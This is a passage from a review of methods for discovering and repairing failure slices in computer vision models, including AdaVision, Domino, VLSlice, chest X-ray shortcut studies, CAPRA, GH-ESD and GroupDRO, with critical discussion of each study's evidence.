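*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, which retrieves test images instead of generating them. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", CLIP retrieves matching images, and the user marks some of the tested model's answers as right, wrong or off-topic. AdaVision then combines the embeddings of up to three marked images, favouring failures, and searches again at a point between this combination and the topic's text embedding. GPT-3 suggests further topics based on those with high failure rates.

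Forty people with training in machine learning used AdaVision and a plain CLIP search, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. They found, for example, that Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. With AdaVision, 12 people found two or more distinct failing topics, and the other 28 found one or none. Only one person found two or more with the plain search.

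Gao and colleagues also checked whether the topics described real weaknesses. They took five topics for each of six ImageNet classes, collected 50 new images per topic, and did the same with descriptions from two versions of Domino that used different caption writers. The table gives the share of new images that each classifier got wrong:

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
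| The class name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These results are more convincing than a count of failures because the images weren't used to suggest the topics. They also make Domino look better than it is, because Gao and colleagues left out its meaningless descriptions, which made up 62% of those from BERT and 33% of those from OFA.

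But Domino had far fewer images to work with than AdaVision. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, and ViT-H/14 misclassified about 11% of those in the classes tested, so Domino had around six errors per class to learn from. AdaVision could search billions of images, and the comparison used its five topics with the most failures. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. The experiment therefore shows the value of combining a person with a large image collection, but not how much of that value comes from the person.

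LAION-5B's size helps users find rare failures. A validation set may contain no images of bananas on kitchen worktops, but LAION-5B probably contains many. It is much less suitable for specialist images such as medical scans. The failure rates apply to images that CLIP retrieves for a topic, which may be easier or harder than the images the model processes in use.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

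Johnson and colleagues tested whether people's descriptions of slices were true, whereas most earlier human evaluations of slice discovery had tested whether people could describe a group. They trained an ordinary detector on COCO photographs without planting any failures, and produced 60 slices of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Twenty slices came from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot, and the other 20 were random samples of the detector's errors, which imitate the simplest way of inspecting a model's mistakes.

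Fifteen computer-science students each examined 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw up to 20 images, wrote one hypothesis describing where the model underperforms, marked the images that matched it, and rated how hard it was to write. Three students examined each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each hypothesis. They found at least 15 for 136 of the hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample from the same class. By this standard, 70 of the 136 were correct. The table also shows the results with two other ways of measuring the gap:

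| How they measured the gap | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's best matches for the hypothesis and for the class name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| The same matches for the hypothesis, compared with the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Images that fit the hypothesis better than the class name, compared with the whole class | 48% | 67% | 89% |

On the main measure, only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). The p-value was 0.38 for PlaneSpot against random errors and 0.06 for Domino against PlaneSpot. The three methods ranked in the same order on every measure, and the team, which had developed PlaneSpot, had no obvious reason to favour Domino. The percentages are much less certain than the ranking because they depend heavily on which images CLIP retrieves.

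The significance tests also treated the hypotheses as independent, although three of them came from each slice and up to 12 from each person. With 15 people and 20 slices per method, the evidence is weaker than 136 independent results would be.

About a third of the time, participants who saw random errors formed a correct hypothesis. Participants first saw 40 random images of the class, so they could notice what was unusually common among the errors. A developer could make the same comparison without special software.

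The groups from Domino and PlaneSpot were easier to describe. On average, a participant's description matched about 13 of the 20 images, compared with about 9 for random errors. But the number of matching images did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that matched at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from those two methods. A method that selects errors can return a coherent set of failures from a larger group that the model handles well.

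The correlation between fit and correctness was only 0.06. The sample of fewer than 90 hypotheses is large enough to rule out a strong relationship, but not a modest one. A developer therefore should not treat a tidy group of pictures as proof that a hypothesis is correct.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three people describing a slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because Johnson and colleagues treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did. Disagreement can be useful if a team tests every description, since more than one may be correct.

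The students worked with everyday objects and had no special knowledge of the subject. A doctor looking at X-rays might do much better, as the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did. The study also provides little evidence about rare failures. The researchers could not test 44 hypotheses because they found too few matching images, and these hypotheses probably covered many of the rarest groups.

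### Showing people counter-examples

Several participants wanted to see the model's results on more images, and one wanted to know "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Many tools respond to a hypothesis by retrieving similar examples or likely failures. This can strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving counter-examples instead. For the hypothesis that a detector misses stop signs in snow, these would be snowy stop signs that it detected.

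VLSlice already had a feature of this kind. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, designed it to examine what models such as CLIP associate with different images. It needs no labels, so it measures associations rather than errors. A user enters a plain caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a more specific one, such as "a photo of a CEO". VLSlice then calculates for each image:

change = percentile for the specific caption − percentile for the plain caption

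VLSlice ranks images by how well they match each of two phrases, such as "person" and "CEO", and measures how each image's rank changes from one to the other. An image that matches "person" better than 60% of the images do, and "CEO" better than 90% of them, has a change of 0.3. VLSlice then clusters images that look alike and have similar changes. Once the user has started a slice, the tool can show similar clusters, or "counterfactual" ones that look similar but have the opposite change on average.

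For example, a user might notice that CLIP associates people wearing glasses with CEOs. Similar clusters contain more men with glasses and seem to confirm this, but a counterfactual cluster contains women with glasses, for whom the association is reversed. A better hypothesis is therefore that CLIP associates men wearing glasses with CEOs.

In an experiment, 22 people with a background in machine learning used either VLSlice or a simple list of images sorted by the change. VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task, and their slices were more coherent, as measured by asking annotators to spot images that did not belong. List users were still fairly confident in their slices, rating their coherence 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for VLSlice users. Several list users labelled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A VLSlice user who collected a similar group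 renamed it "men in suits" after looking at the counterfactual clusters.

This result is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of counter-examples, because the list also lacked clusters, filters and plots. The evidence is weakest for the intended benefit of counterfactual clusters, which is to stop people from collecting an unrepresentative part of a concept. VLSlice users missed fewer relevant images on average, but the difference was not significant, and in one of the two tasks they missed more. A better experiment would give all participants the same tool, show counter-examples to only half of them, and test the resulting hypotheses on new data.

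Counter-examples can also mislead a person who sees nothing else. Someone shown only ten snowy signs that the detector found, or only ten that it missed, cannot tell whether its error rate on snowy signs is 40%.

Failing to find a bias is also weak evidence that none exists. Slyman and colleagues warn against using VLSlice to argue that a bias is absent, because the tool selects images using the model under test. If that model cannot count, for example, it may fail to retrieve photographs of two people, and users will not see how it treats them.

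### Teaching users where a model fails

A failure hypothesis can help a model's users as well as its developers. Someone who knows that a language model is bad at a type of question can avoid asking it questions of that type. The earlier attempt by Mozannar and colleagues (2023) to teach people such patterns improved their accuracy when they worked with an image model, but not when they answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

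Stringham and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure for this purpose, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the model and still be unable to answer the question. They reused Mozannar and colleagues' questions and descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, but asked people only whether they would use the model for each question (yes, no or uncertain). Twenty participants judged 20 questions, studied the descriptions, and judged the same questions again.

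Eighteen of the 20 did better the second time, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). It was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for the others. The lesson did not help with every subject:

| Subject | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
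| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Most of the subjects where predictions improved appeared by name in the descriptions. The subjects where predictions got worse did not, and participants seem to have applied the wrong description to them. According to one description, the model usually does well on sociology, and participants may have extended this to moral scenarios. They predicted failure on moral scenarios 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards. A vague description can therefore make people trust a model more on questions it gets wrong.

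The overall improvement may also exaggerate how much people learned about the model. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and scores on these rose from 0% to 63%. Nobody could have known before the lesson which questions the descriptions would leave out. If these five were among the 20 questions counted in the total, they alone would raise the average by about 16 points, roughly the whole improvement.

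No control group judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain could come from familiarity. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but found many of their answers careless or based on a misunderstanding of the task. Ordinary users might learn less from the same lesson.

The study did not measure whether the participants answered more questions correctly with the model's help. Its results are compatible with Mozannar and colleagues' finding, because recognising a likely error helps only if the person can get the answer another way.

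## Failures in real models that no experimenter planted, and attempts to repair them

Because planted failures may not resemble natural ones, several teams have searched for failures in models they trained in the ordinary way, often with test data from other hospitals. These studies can reveal failures that nobody had thought of, but they cannot measure a discovery rate.

### Chest drains, ECG cables and the gap between men and women

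Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, studied chest X-ray classifiers for pneumothorax and for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They wanted to explain a finding by Larrazabal and colleagues that such classifiers did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even after training on equal numbers of men and women.

The team clustered the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, treating patients with and without the disease separately. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer (1 or 0). A healthy patient given a 90% chance of disease has a squared error of 0.81, while one given a 60% chance has a squared error of 0.36, although both count equally as mistakes when measuring accuracy.

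For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters differed in how many X-rays showed a chest drain, the cue that a radiologist had already found by reading errors. For atelectasis, the team looked at the images and noticed cables from heart monitors. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of four clusters to check:

| Share of X-rays with ECG cables | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
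| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

A model that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern, and the differences are far too large to be chance. But the model may be responding to something that tends to accompany cables, such as the way hospitals X-ray seriously ill patients. Editing the cables out of the images and rerunning the model would help distinguish these explanations.

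Drains also seem to explain much of the gap in the classifier's performance between men and women. In the CheXpert dataset, 23.0% of men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The classifier's AUC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set (p < 0.001), but not after Olesen and colleagues balanced the test set so that the same share of men and women had drains (p > 0.1). The second result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but it suggests a remedy other than adding more women to the training data, which would not stop a model from relying on drains.

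### Clustering X-rays by their frequency spectrum

People can see drains and cables, but may not notice differences in sharpness, noise or image processing. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that clustering embeddings can miss failures caused by such differences. Training encourages a network to discard nuisance variation, meaning differences that have nothing to do with the diagnosis, so its embeddings may no longer contain the irregularities that cause it to fail. They therefore cluster the images themselves:

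1. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies capture broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies capture edges, fine detail and noise.
2. Average the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions, which reduces the image to a single curve.
3. Calculate the distance between two images as 1 minus the correlation of their curves. Two curves of the same shape have a distance of 0, even if one is twice as high.
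4. Cluster the images by these distances.

The team trained classifiers on CheXpert for atelectasis, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The team tested the classifiers on CheXpert and three outside datasets (MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray14).

In the first experiment, they pooled all four test sets and measured how much AUC varied between spectral clusters. As a control, they formed random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of positive and negative cases. AUC varied more between the spectral clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much, whether there were two clusters or ten.

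Pooling the datasets makes this result hard to interpret. For atelectasis, AUC was 0.888 on PadChest and 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR. If X-rays from different hospitals have different spectra, the clusters may partly group the images by hospital, which is already recorded. The random groups do not control for this.

The second experiment avoids the problem by clustering each outside dataset separately. Halimi and colleagues merged all the clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of atypical X-rays. The table shows how AUC in that group differed from AUC on the whole test set:

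| | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | −0.072 | −0.190 | −0.021 |
| Atelectasis | +0.043 | −0.209 | −0.041 |
| Pleural effusion | +0.036 | −0.127 | −0.190 |

AUC was lower in seven of the nine groups, and much lower in four of them. For pleural effusion on the NIH data, AUC was 0.645 in the atypical group, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 in groups split by age, sex or X-ray view. On CheXpert, which the models were trained on, the atypical group did not stand out.

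Individual figures are uncertain because the groups are probably small, and the experiment had no random control. The atypical X-rays may also each be unusual in a different way. A developer learns that the model is less reliable on unusual spectra, but gets no description of a slice to collect more data for.

Taken literally, the argument about embeddings conflicts with Sohoni and colleagues' point that the last hidden layer must partly separate groups that differ in accuracy. But the affected images may not form their own cluster. If blur makes the model mistake diseased lungs for healthy ones, the blurred X-rays will lie near those of healthy patients, along with cases the model missed for other reasons.

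Olesen and colleagues found real failures by clustering a classifier's own embeddings. However, drains and cables tend to accompany the diagnosis, so encoding them could help the network predict it. Blur may be unrelated to the diagnosis, in which case encoding it would not help.

Halimi and colleagues compared their method with two methods of detecting unusual images, but not with any that finds slices by clustering embeddings. The groups from those two methods had a lower AUC in five and six of the nine tests, respectively. A more direct experiment would be to blur a known set of X-rays and see whether spectra or embeddings recover them better.

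### Predicting attributes that nobody recorded

When hospitals have no record of a patient's age, the camera used or the image quality, another approach is to predict these attributes from the images. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPRA, which trains a model to predict each attribute, then uses a small set of images with known attributes to correct the predicted probabilities. For example, if images labelled "poor quality" by the model often turn out to be fair, CAPRA moves some of the probability from "poor" to "fair". It gives more weight to attributes that it can predict well and on which the diagnostic model's performance varies.

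Age had the largest performance gap for photographs of the retina (18.2 percentage points of balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes), and body location had the largest for skin lesions (50.3 points). The second figure may be inflated because groups could have as few as 20 images, an average of fewer than three for each of the seven lesion types.

On the retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed with the most important recorded attribute for 83% of images, compared with 37% for ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of what influenced the model. This is a weak test because CAPRA learned to predict those attributes and ExMap did not. On chest X-rays, ExMap's groups agreed more often than CAPRA's (84% compared with 71%).

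ExMap's chest X-ray groups also differed more in performance, by 63 points compared with 23. Li and colleagues count a smaller difference as better, but someone searching for failures might prefer the groups that differ most, if they are large enough to trust. CAPRA's groups are easier to understand because each has a name, but CAPRA cannot name an attribute that isn't on its list, such as the presence of a drain.

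### Hypotheses about parts of an image

An object detector may find nine cars in a photograph and miss a tenth behind a tree. Methods that mark the whole photograph as an error don't record which car the detector missed. *GH-ESD* tests hypotheses on individual objects instead.

A language model first lists conditions that could make the task hard, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Further hypotheses come from captions of regions in the actual images. For each object, a vision-language model then answers whether the hypothesis fits, and GH-ESD converts its preference for "yes" over "no" into a score:

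score = e^(yes) ÷ (e^(yes) + e^(no))

Here "yes" and "no" stand for the values the model assigns to those two words before choosing one. If these values are 2 and 0, the score is 0.88.

GH-ESD keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line to error against score. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, which means the error rate rises by more than two percentage points for each 0.1 increase in score. The hypothesis "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed, but "very distant cars" failed because errors did not rise consistently.

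Choosing the steepest of many windows tends to pick out chance results, especially as a window can contain as few as five objects. A version with a significance test and a correction for multiple hypotheses did about equally well, which is reassuring. The method may also reject real failures. If a detector misses 60% of the bicycles behind people, and all of those bicycles score close to 1, there may be no upward trend.

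On GESD, the benchmark of expert-defined failures, GH-ESD returned 102 slices, and a language model judged that 74% of them matched a known failure. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, which would take far longer to check, and 36% of them matched.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from failures that a language model could anticipate. Its precision-at-10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses from general knowledge, 0.21 with only those from the images, and 0.73 with both. The method is useful for finding common difficulties such as partly hidden objects, but these results are less encouraging for failures that nobody would expect.

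### How teams learn of failures and repair them

Product teams often learn of failures only once people are using the product. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Apple for building and monitoring products, such as one that answers factual questions. Engineers read the product's logs, define slices such as "nutrition-related queries", and add or correct labels in the slices where the model performs badly. Products commonly have hundreds of important slices, and one with only 0.1% of the queries can matter a great deal if it belongs to an advertised feature.

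A new feature has no usage logs, so engineers may have to invent examples before release, as many of the practitioners interviewed for Zeno did when looking for failures. Users are therefore likely to be the first to encounter a rare failure that nobody imagined.

Once a team knows about a slice, it can collect more examples, as HiBug2 did for pictures of bears. If there are no more to collect, it can give the existing ones more weight in training. For a slice with 1% of the training data, multiplying the weight by ten raises its share of the total weight to about 9%. GroupDRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues, adjusts such weights automatically. After each training step, it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, so groups with high losses gradually count for more.

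A team can also give the model extra capacity for the slice. In *Slice-based Learning*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with slicing functions, such as a rule that detects night-time images by their brightness. For each slice, they add a small component that learns from examples in that slice and another that estimates whether a new input belongs to it. The model combines the components according to these estimates and their confidence, so it doesn't need the original rules in use.

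| Task | Overall score, before → after | Average gain on slices | Largest gain on a slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (Matthews correlation × 100) | 57.8 → 58.3 | +2.5 | +19.0 |
| Language inference (F1) | 67.0 → 69.5 | +4.6 | +10.9 |
| Detecting cyclists (F1) | 39.4 → 40.9 | +2.3 | +15.6 |

The average gains are a better guide than the largest ones, which come from the best result among several slices. The cyclist result is less reliable than the others because its validation and test images were alternating groups of five frames from a single video. Still, the method improved the slices without lowering the overall scores, and it made the models only 10% to 12% larger.

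Overton uses the same technique. Ré and colleagues report that one product's F1 score on a slice of rare, complex queries rose by more than 50 points with the same training data. This is the most striking evidence here that a team can repair a rare failure in a real product, though it is a company's account of a single success.

The evidence for repairing an object detector is harder to judge. *GH-ESD* reports an attempt to improve the detection of bicycles partly hidden by people. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while a version of GroupDRO that used the discovered slice raised it to 33.6. But the GroupDRO model's learning rate was five times as high, which could explain some of the difference.

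The automatic reweighting can't have contributed much. The settings imply about 2,000 training steps with η at 0.00001, so if one group's loss stayed 1 higher than another's throughout, that group would end with only about 2% more weight. Starting with equal weights for groups of different sizes may have helped more. The reported scores cover all bicycles, so they do not show how much the hidden ones improved.

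Finding a slice accurately does not guarantee a good repair. *GH-ESD* compares four discovery methods on the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA photographs. One of them, *LADDER* (2024), uses language to find slices and then trains a classifier for each. Another, FACTS, strengthens a model's reliance on misleading cues to make its errors easier to find.

| Method | Precision-at-10 | Worst-group accuracy after repair |
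|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 88.2% |
| LADDER | 0.85 | 87.8% |
| Domino | 0.90 | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 0.90 | 60.0% |

Domino and FACTS had the same precision and used the same repair procedure, yet their results differed by 23 points. Getting ten examples right is weak evidence that a method will also get right the hundreds of others that a repair needs. On Waterbirds, all four methods ended within two points of one another.

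CAPRA's groups helped more consistently. Li and colleagues used them with five existing training methods on three datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest method on chest X-rays, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%.

### When fixing one shortcut makes another failure worse

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study models with more than one shortcut. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of car, and in 95% an object beside the car does too, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses when these cues are misleading:

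| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO with both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A developer who knew only about the background would see that failure shrink, while the loss from misleading objects more than doubled.

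Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simple linear model. Each cue adds its strength to the right answer when it agrees with it and subtracts it when it disagrees, and the model is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1, and the background and object each have a strength of 2:

| Misleading cue | Total before repair | Total after removing reliance on background |
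|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Object | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Both | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

After the repair, the model misclassifies cars with misleading objects, even though it relies on objects no more than before. The repair removed the background cue that had helped it classify these cars correctly. The lowest total still improves, from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

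The same pattern appeared in photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the model's reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. Reporting only worst-group accuracy would therefore hide the harm to other groups.

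Alavi removed the shortcuts by training on edited images, such as ones with the background replaced. This works only if the edits leave the bird unchanged. When 5% of the edits swapped in the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy after the background repair was 63.4% instead of 93.4%. Automatically generated edits were also less effective than exact ones, largely because many failed to change the background. On the standard Waterbirds data, they raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 80.0%, while exact edits raised it to 93.5%.

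There is less evidence of side effects from repairing natural shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that ImageNet models associate a watermark in Chinese characters with cardboard boxes, because many training pictures of boxes carry one. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made a model less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on boxes by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of three images out of the 50 test images of boxes.

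After any repair, a developer should measure every known slice again, including those where the model was already doing well. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that such tests cannot rule out that the model relies on a shortcut nobody has identified.

If a repair fails or its side effects are unacceptable, the developer can restrict the model's use. A hospital could send X-rays with atypical spectra to a radiologist without waiting for the model's answer, because it can identify them before anyone makes a diagnosis. In Halimi and colleagues' tests, this would have sent radiologists many X-rays on which the models did badly. On PadChest, it would also have sent them X-rays on which two of the three models did better than usual.
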